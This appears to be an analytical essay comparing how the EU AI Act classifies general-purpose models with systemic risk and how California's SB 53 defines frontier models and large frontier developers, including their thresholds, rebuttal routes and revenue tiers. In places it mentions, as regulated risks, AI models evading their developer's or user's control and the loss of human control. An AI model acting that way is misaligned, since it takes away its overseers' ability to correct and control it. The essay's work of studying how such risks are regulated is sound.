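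The example about image resolution is puzzling because the criterion mentions models that turn text into images, whereas this model starts from an image. On a strict reading, it should not meet the criterion. The result is the same either way, because the criterion is only indicative. A model can meet it and still not be general-purpose because it is exceptionally narrow, or fail it and still be general-purpose because it is exceptionally versatile. Developers of small, versatile models therefore cannot safely rely on the number alone. *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, an expert study for the Commission, proposes measuring generality directly by testing models in four cognitive domains, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning. The Commission has left open whether it will use benchmarks for this purpose in future.

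Only general-purpose models can be in the systemic-risk class, so a narrow model is excluded however dangerous it is. The hypothetical biology model that can suggest ways to make a virus spread more easily would be frontier AI on most readings of the Bletchley Declaration, but it would be outside the EU class unless it could also do a wide range of other things.

### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

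Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is very close to the comparison in the Bletchley Declaration, but without the word "today's". The European Commission, at least for its own purposes, expects the level to change as capabilities increase, and compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the provider's notification.

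The name "high-impact" is misleading, since the definition concerns only a model's rank. Article 3(65) adds a requirement of impact. Under it, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". For example, a flaw in one model might pass into thousands of products that other companies have built on it.

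Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to place a general-purpose AI model in the class, and nobody has to show that the particular model poses a systemic risk. The legislators assumed that systemic risk comes with such capabilities, as they explained in recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. Whether a particular model is risky comes up mainly when its provider contests its classification.

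### Entry by capability

The first way for a model to qualify is to have high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(a) calls for these to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission had not specified these tools and methods when it issued its guidelines, so in practice classification relies on the presumption in Article 51(2). A general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In its answers to common questions, the Commission calls this route the "compute threshold condition", although the article is about capabilities.

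A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be in the class unless its provider shows otherwise, but a model trained with less is not presumed to be outside it. For example, a developer might rely heavily on distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and match the best models in the world with a total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That model would have high-impact capabilities, so it would belong to the class as soon as it acquired them.

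Article 52(1), read literally, also obliges this developer to notify the Commission. But under the Commission's guidelines, only a compute threshold can trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts other benchmarks or indicators. On that reading, the developer would have to carry out all the safety duties for models with systemic risk without having to tell the Commission that its model is one.

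### Entry by designation

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. In deciding this, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel supports the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

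| Annex XIII | What the Commission considers | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The number of parameters | Ability, by proxy |
| (b) | The quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Ability, by proxy |
| (c) | Training compute, or other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy use | Ability, by proxy |
| (d) | Types of input and output, including specific ones such as biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type | Ability |
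| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Ability |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market through reach | Reach |
| (g) | The number of registered end-users | Reach |

For criterion (f), the Annex presumes a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption settles only that criterion, which the Commission must weigh with the rest in an overall assessment. It therefore has much less force than the compute threshold, which puts a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the class until the provider rebuts the presumption that it belongs there. The Annex gives no figure for end-users.

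It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a mediocre model just because it was popular. Article 51(1)(b) seems to allow this because it accepts an equivalent impact instead of equivalent capabilities, and recital 111 refers to a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the definition of systemic risk requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks. Applying that requirement strictly would give the words about impact in Article 51 little effect, while ignoring it would remove part of the definition. A court might give effect to both provisions by letting reach decide the matter only for a model that is already near the frontier.

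Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act does let the Commission take reach into account. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They are mostly concerned with risks from bias. A chatbot that gives slanted answers about politics or repeats gender stereotypes does little harm in a single conversation, but it could gradually shift opinion if millions of people used it, even if it were not especially capable. They accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think this kind of harm is almost certainly happening already, whereas there is no consensus on how likely the catastrophic risks are.

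Measuring reach would be harder than counting business customers. Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering a model through an app or a programming interface report how many people use it each month, with an exemption for small services. They reject surveys because people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it. Download counts are no better because they measure a model's popularity, not how many people use it. The proposal would also put more models in the class, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion based solely on reach could burden more providers and dilute the Act's focus on frontier capabilities.

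### Notice, rebuttal and decision

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it becomes known that the model will exceed the threshold. Because developers allocate computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notice may therefore arrive months before there is a finished model to test. It should include the estimate, to two significant figures, and how the company arrived at it. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute in case the model exceeds it later.

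With its notice, the company can submit arguments that its model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks, so the presumption is rebuttable. It can argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones and therefore cannot pose risks specific to their capabilities. It can also concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it presents systemic risks.

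A company bears a high burden of proof if it wants to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. Its arguments must "manifestly" call that presumption into question. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete, and strongly advises companies to add details such as the model's architecture, data processing and expected use of tools. It will also consider how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption would be harder to rebut for a model at 10^26 than for one at 1.1 × 10^25. Safeguards do not count, so a company cannot remove a model from the class by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

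Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft of its decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. The duties apply from the time the model meets the condition, and if the Commission accepts the arguments, they end only when the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or its information proves seriously wrong. The Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

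A provider that fails to give required notice of a model can face a fine. The Commission can then designate the model, and the provider's duties apply from the date the model first met the condition. If a model qualifies only under Annex XIII, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. That provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any refusal, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons.

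Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider whose model entered the category through the compute presumption. That provider must present its arguments with the notification, which could become a problem as models age. The largest Llama 3 model is above the threshold, but stronger models have long surpassed it. If Meta notified it today, it could make a good case that the model no longer matched the most advanced ones. A provider that notified a leading model in 2025 may have an equally good case by 2027 but would have no set procedure for making it.

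A comparison by rank could also exclude a dangerous model. Heron, the hypothetical model that can help with a biological weapon but trails an older rival, would be presumed to be in the class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer could then argue that Heron does not match the most advanced models. The Commission might reply that it comes close enough, or designate it because its impact is equivalent. Neither approach is sure to succeed, because the Act does not specify how close a model must come, and a designation would depend on an overall assessment.

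### The class in practice

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation or accepted rebuttal. Some providers may have presented arguments in private.

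The class has members. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of technical meetings with the providers of the most advanced models, most of whom have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The AI Office must therefore have a working view of who belongs to the class, though the public cannot consult it.

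Designation seems to have received less attention. Citing an internal Commission document, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported in February that the rules the Commission had de-prioritised for the year included the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Until then, training compute was probably the only route to systemic-risk status in regular use.

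### How many models are "most advanced"?

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models but does not specify how many models those are. The class could consist of the best model and perhaps one or two equals if only the best one counts, or include most of the models in widespread use if the best fifty count. The European Commission's page about the code of practice refers to a "small number of providers" of the most advanced models, which suggests a narrow class, although a few providers can have many models between them.

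Critics can go further and call the definition circular when it is read with the Commission's guidelines. On its own, Article 3(64) is vague but not circular, because a regulator could rank models by ability without knowing their legal status. The guidelines, however, treat having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being among the most advanced models. A model then has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, which are themselves the models with high-impact capabilities, so nobody could derive a cut-off from the definition.

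In another study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, try to make the comparison measurable. They start with the scores of more than 30 models on four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, GPQA-diamond hard science questions, MATH-level-5 difficult mathematics and HumanEval programming. Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the others. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, and they interpret the result as general capability:

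Score = 3.27G + 2.60K + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

Here G is the model's result on GPQA-diamond, K on MMLU-Pro, M on MATH-level-5 and P on HumanEval, each as a fraction. A regulator then picks a reference model on the border of the class and uses its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whose score is 0.99. A model that answered 70% of MMLU-Pro correctly, 45% of GPQA-diamond, 50% of MATH-level-5 and 88% of HumanEval would score about 0.93, just below the threshold. Two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would raise its score to about 1.00, and it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

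The formula ranks models, but the regulator still has to choose the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority, based on "legal, policy and risk considerations". They recommend updating the threshold every six months so that it separates the weakest of the most advanced models from the strongest of the others. The authority must therefore first decide which models are the most advanced. A threshold based on GPT-4o would now cover a very large number of models, while one based on the current leader would exclude nearly all of them.

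The compute presumption limits the damage from this circularity, because it gives most companies an answer. A provider that trained its model with more than 10^25 FLOP and accepts the classification doesn't need to know how many models count as most advanced. But a provider that wants to rebut the presumption has to prove that its model falls short of a group whose members the Commission has not named, which fits badly with the principle of legal certainty. If the Commission published the list, the provider could compare its model's results with those of the weakest models on it.

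A developer below the threshold faces more uncertainty. It has no presumption to rebut and no official benchmark to consult, yet the duties apply automatically if its model is capable enough. A heavy fine would be hard to justify in those circumstances, so the Commission might well prefer to designate the model, which gives the developer a clear date for compliance.

Another objection, made by Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, is that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria and internal know-how. EU legislators chose the 10^25 figure, but the provider estimates its own compute and, in a rebuttal, selects and reports the benchmark results. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that if a regulator gets a substantially better score from a model with the provider's stated methods, the regulator's score should prevail. The Commission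 has had the power to run its own evaluations since August 2026, so it can check for such discrepancies.

### Four risks or many

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) covers many more kinds of harm than those that get the most attention under the Act. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and damage to democratic processes are not among them, although the definition refers to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

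According to Röttger and colleagues, the experts explained in the third draft of the code that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They put risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination in a separate list for possible consideration. They had a good textual argument, since Article 3(65) begins by defining systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. A model needs considerable ability to help someone design a pathogen, but even a weak model can discriminate.

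However, the legislators must have thought that advanced capabilities could create some risks to fundamental rights, because they mentioned those rights in the same definition. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the Commission's vice-president while the code was in draft, cites this definition and a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that the legislature must lay down essential rules in the basic legislation and may not delegate them. If that principle applies here, experts drafting a voluntary code cannot narrow what the Act means by systemic risk.

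When the European Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it named all four risks and added threats to fundamental rights, so its description is now closer to the Act than to the code's list of four. The code may also have room for more risks than it lists. Röttger and colleagues found that most of the duties in the third draft were general enough to apply to bias, because a provider could report on bias in the same document as dangerous capabilities.

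The four risks could affect which models leave the class, although they do not determine which enter it. In the other Heron scenario, the model beats its older rival on general benchmarks, but thorough tests establish that it gives no meaningful help with weapons or cyberattacks and cannot evade control. If systemic risk meant only the four risks, the developer would have a fair chance of rebuttal if it also addressed manipulation. Under the full definition, the developer would also have to show that Heron's advanced capabilities posed no large-scale risk to public health, fundamental rights or society, which would be difficult for almost any capable model with millions of users.

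## California's frontier model and large frontier developer

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. This avoids the comparison with other models that makes the EU class so hard to define precisely. A developer cannot rebut the classification by showing that its model is mediocre or harmless, and no official can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The developer's revenue, which the EU ignores when it classifies a model, determines how heavy the duties are.

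### The nested definitions

SB 53's categories are nested. The act, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't lower its total by doing part of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning.

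A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. Under this wording it remains one permanently, because a company that trained a frontier model in 2025 will still have trained one in 2035.

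A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Membership in this category, unlike in the wider class of frontier developers, can therefore change every January. The codified definitions in Counsel Stack, a legal database, describe an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, so parents, subsidiaries and sister companies all count.

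EU law has no counterpart to the condition about design and only requires that a model display generality. California's wording leaves room for a developer to argue that it built a versatile model for a single purpose. That argument would be hard to believe for a model trained on a crawl of the web, but it might be more convincing for a large model that was trained on scientific papers and turned out to be good at other things. A model trained only on genetic sequences almost certainly falls outside California's definition, however much compute it took and however dangerous it is.

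Apart from requiring generality, these definitions don't depend on what a model can do or on harm. Heron, the hypothetical model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, is a frontier model if its training took 2 × 10^26 operations but not if it took 8 × 10^25. The same is true of the other Heron, which tops the benchmarks but has no dangerous ability.

### Where danger comes in

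The legislature dealt with danger in a separate definition, "catastrophic risk", which limits what most of the duties are about. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

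- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act requires both harm on this scale and one of these three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank summary, lists the casualty and damage figures next to the conduct as if either the scale or any one kind of conduct were enough. Under the act, a model that might evade its developer's control but could not cause harm on that scale poses no catastrophic risk. Neither does a model that might give thousands of patients fatal medical advice, unless it did so while evading control.

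The definition also excludes information that a model provides if people can already find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its own model because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information. Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded, as is harm caused by a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as a loss of property.

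A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step while it shuts down a power grid, the attack probably falls outside the definition. Help with a weapon counts even if a person is in charge throughout. California's definition does not cover discrimination, voter manipulation or damage to democratic institutions, which the EU's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include.

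Some duties apply even when there is no catastrophic risk. A developer must publish a basic report on every new frontier model it releases, even a harmless one. It must also report certain "critical safety incidents" in which only one person is hurt, such as a loss of control of a frontier model that injures someone.

The main part of the act defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so the definition excludes risks from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if that model could kill thousands. The whistleblower provisions, which are in California's Labor Code, are broader because their own definition of catastrophic risk uses "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a grave danger from one of the company's smaller models. If the company has never trained or begun to train a frontier model,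 these provisions do not protect its employees, though California's general whistleblower law still might.

### Two tiers of duty

Most of the requirements apply only to companies that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). The table below shows how the requirements are divided.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
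|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, with a website and a means of contact | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
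| Internal use of frontier models | No duty | Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No further duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
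| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety employees, and inform them of their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | None under the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a guide for businesses, mentions penalties of up to $1 million without stating this limit. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the state's Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty from it under the act. Employees, however, can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and a court can award them attorney's fees if they win.

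Because of the revenue test, a smaller frontier developer has to describe its model but does not have to explain how it manages danger. Most of the duties it does have are difficult to enforce.

### From one class of developer to two

The two tiers came late in the bill's history. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version with a single class. A "large developer" was anyone, regardless of revenue, who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the vetoed SB 1047 had also used. A large developer had duties for all its foundation models, including those far below the threshold. If it left any of them out of its safety protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk, it had to explain how it decided that.

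At that hearing, the committee proposed a second condition, annual revenue of more than $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the bill's author accepted it. Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. The amendments also lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50. A legislative finding that the 10^26 threshold "captures only highly resourced developers" is also missing from the enacted law. It would have been hard to reconcile with the revenue test, since there is little need for one if the compute threshold already selects only rich companies.

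The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the report by Bommasani and colleagues, but this was a loose reading of their advice. The report recommended that compute, if lawmakers used it at all, should be an easily applied initial filter for developers that might deserve closer scrutiny. Revenue does not provide that scrutiny, because it gives no information about the model. The report does accept that a revenue test may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage start-ups, since a threshold should match the purpose of the rule.

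The bill was amended again on 5 September. The amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, created the lower tier and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, written for a hearing on 11 September. The committee says the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns but does not explain the choice of $500 million.

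The September changes reduced the duties of some developers and added to those of others. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under the July amendments and now has only the basic ones. One with $20 million was below the July revenue threshold and would have had no duties, but it acquired the basic ones in September. The biggest companies were far above either threshold, so the removal of smaller foundation models probably mattered more to them than the new revenue figure. Their frameworks no longer had to cover the smaller, cheaper models they release alongside their flagships.

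The July version also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Now only the legislature can change the definitions. The California Department of Technology advises it on changes, and took public comments until 1 June 2026.

### The case for regulating companies

While the bill was in committee, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argued that a frontier AI law should select companies instead of models. Both approaches impose duties on companies, but they differ in which companies they cover. SB 1047 and the early version of SB 53 covered companies that trained a sufficiently large model. The paper favors choosing companies by a characteristic of the company itself, such as its annual spending on AI research, and then regulating its risky activities as a whole.

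Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the premise that much of the risk comes from a company's activity as a whole rather than any one model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds dangerous models of its own. It might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous information about biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be alarming alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A rule that required examining only the more powerful model would miss this risk.

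Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI model in wide use is more like a financial product than a drug, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does afterwards, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one by one. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, and American law regulates many financial firms as firms.

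Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that legal tests based on models go out of date quickly. Supporters of SB 1047 meant its compute threshold to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. But OpenAI's next advance, the o1 series of 2024, came largely from training models to reason before answering, and the small o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the threshold, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will also cover models nowhere near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want the law to refer directly to dangerous capabilities either, at least while experts still disagree about how to identify them. Such a law would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation.

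The remaining premise is that companies are easier to identify and track than models. Proponents of company-based rules estimate that only five to ten firms in the United States develop frontier systems, each at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The list of these firms changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and legislators without technical training can follow it. A company-based rule also avoids the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, a question that arises whenever a law requires a report on each "new" model. Regulators could instead require companies to disclose periodically any major new capabilities they had found in their systems.

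They conclude from these premises that the main trigger should be a characteristic of the company. Their sample clause covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and would consider a test based on compute spending alone.

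The premise about a company's whole activity is persuasive, but it supports broad duties more than a company-based trigger. A law could use a model to identify the company and then regulate everything risky the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The case for their trigger therefore depends mostly on the claims that model tests become outdated and that companies are easier to identify.

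The second of these claims is weaker than it looks, because the sample clause still has to define the technology. It defines "covered" research as work on models trained on extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above typical human cognition. The clause applies this test of generality and capability to a research budget, and a large technology company could argue for years about which engineers' salaries belong in that budget. Revenue is a cruder measure, but most large companies already calculate it for their accounts.

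SB 53 as enacted is one of the hybrids that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, since it requires both a model test and a company test to be met. Some of the duties on large developers reflect Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern with the whole company. The framework must address internal governance, internal use and the security of unreleased model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy the model. But it has to cover only frontier models. A company that carelessly loses an algorithmic secret has not necessarily broken any promise the act required it to make. The weaker model in their biology example would also fall outside the framework if it were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The July version, under which one large model brought all of a company's foundation models into scope, was closer to what they recommend.

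### Objections to a company test

A developer could avoid qualifying by dividing its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spent enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that any attempt would be conspicuous because there are so few firms at the frontier. SB 53 largely removes this problem for its revenue threshold by including affiliates' revenue.

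Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that a company test would miss dangerous models from smaller firms. They concede that regulating a handful of large companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help make a biological weapon, and that they have no very good answer for the remaining developers. They maintain that the most advanced companies would still pose distinctive risks that needed their own rules, and that society would have to invest heavily in defences. Their argument is a fair defence of having a company test, but not of relying on it alone.

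Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made the same objection to SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly committee's September analysis, they argued that the bill should address the model's risk, not the developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build influential and potentially risky models. They quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who had used the same example to caution against generic tests of company size.

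DeepSeek is a poor example for criticising SB 53's revenue line, however, because it would have been outside the law even without a revenue test. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that DeepSeek's latest models as of October 2025 would not have met the compute threshold, although US government testing had found them much more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable American models. The trade associations also overlooked the lower tier when they wrote that the bill applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

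Bommasani and colleagues also object that tests of company size can cover huge companies from other industries that are merely exploring AI. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its revenue test applies only to companies that train a frontier model. The $1 billion trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest avoids it too, since it counts only spending on AI.

The revenue line benefits only companies that have trained a frontier model or started to, because the compute test already exempts the rest. This makes one argument for the revenue line hard to sustain. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill justified lighter treatment of smaller companies partly on the ground that they are less likely to develop powerful models. Cost is a better argument, since a young company may be less able than a large one to afford the framework and assessments.

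In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation.

### Four cases for the revenue line

When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". This is a useful standard for judging the revenue threshold, because a company can have resources other than revenue.

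A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors, sells nothing, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment is not revenue in ordinary accounting. The act does not define gross revenue, but even if interest on savings counted, $5 billion at 4% a year would bring in only $200 million. The laboratory would not need a safety framework or have to tell the state about risks from its internal use of the model. If it had not released the model to anyone, it would not have to produce the basic report either.

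This laboratory is plainly well resourced, so the definition is under-inclusive by the act's own standard. The aim stated in the findings, to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", does not justify excluding a company that may be at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it in any year it spent more than $1 billion on AI research. New York's RAISE Act, in the version awaiting the governor's signature in late 2025, would probably have covered it too, since the Future of Privacy Forum describes that bill as applying to developers that spent at least $100 million on compute. The Californian test also applies with a delay. If the laboratory began selling its model in 2027 and took in $2 billion that year, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

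The result could be different if one of the investors controlled the laboratory, since that investor's revenue would count. SB 53 does not set a percentage of shares or votes that amounts to control. A technology company with a 40% stake, two board seats and a contract to supply all the computing power might be an affiliate, which could move the laboratory from one tier to the other.

If a subsidiary has 40 employees and $5 million in sales, but its parent has $80 billion in sales, the subsidiary is a large frontier developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model. This is sensible because the group can pay for compliance, and without the affiliate rule any big company could avoid the upper tier by moving its AI team into a new firm.

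The affiliate rule is less obviously right when the companies have only an owner in common. The controlling "person" can presumably be an individual or an investment fund. A start-up whose founder also controls a large car manufacturer is in the upper tier, even if the manufacturer has never funded it. A start-up owned by a fund that also controls a supermarket chain is in the upper tier too. Both start-ups might struggle to pay for the work that the revenue threshold was meant to spare them.

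Suppose four universities jointly train a model above the threshold. Their duties for that model could be very different depending on how they organise the project. If they set up an independent non-profit that none of them controls, only its own revenue counts, and it is probably in the lower tier. If one university runs the project and trains the model itself, all of its revenue may count, including tuition fees and hospital income, and at a large institution this can exceed $500 million. It is also unclear whether research grants count as revenue, or whether a public university is a "person", a term the act does not define.

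The consortium is a remote possibility for now. The Assembly committee notes that academic institutions lack the computing power for research on the scale of large developers. This is one reason SB 53 also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster. But if universities did reach 10^26 operations, their revenue would be a poor measure of their ability to comply, because income from a university hospital does not pay for AI safety staff.

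Finally, suppose a retail conglomerate with $60 billion in revenue uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train one general model, which runs its warehouses and answers customers. The conglomerate is a large frontier developer, with the same duties as a company whose whole business is AI. Bommasani and colleagues worried about a slightly different case, in which a company is only exploring AI. A company that pays for a training run this large is doing more than that. The conglomerate is also well resourced, so the revenue threshold works as intended.

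The compute threshold is more likely to be the problem here. By 2028 the conglomerate's model might be far behind the best and incapable of serious harm, but it would still be a frontier model. The company would have to maintain a framework for managing catastrophic risks that its model did not pose, though the framework could presumably be short. If the company then gave up AI research, it would remain a frontier developer because it had once trained a frontier model, and revenue from its shops would keep it in the large category.

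### Which companies are in each tier

California does not publish a list of frontier developers, and the best public evidence about compute comes from outside estimates. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably follow soon. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney put the number at three, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI.

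Those estimates cover compute but not revenue. OpenAI takes in billions of dollars a year, so it is a large frontier developer if the estimates are right. xAI very probably is one too, whatever its own sales, because Elon Musk controls both it and the rocket company SpaceX, whose revenue counts if the two are affiliates.

Anthropic evidently regards itself as a large frontier developer, or at least expects to become one. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic presents the document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as meeting the law's requirement to publish a framework, which applies only to large frontier developers.

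On this evidence, it is less certain whether Google and Microsoft belonged to the upper tier. Both have far more than $500 million in revenue and would enter it as soon as they began training a model above the compute threshold. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as frontier laboratories with safety practices similar to its own, but this does not establish how much compute they had used. The Assembly committee's September analysis likewise lists DeepSeek's R1 among modern frontier models in the ordinary sense of the term, although DeepSeek's models did not meet the bill's definition. By late 2026 the upper tier has probably grown, since developers have trained another generation of models.

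No company is publicly known to be in the lower tier, which may be empty. Few organisations can afford a training run of 10^26 operations without large sales or a rich parent company. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue is the most likely first member. Smaller companies may join as computing becomes cheaper.

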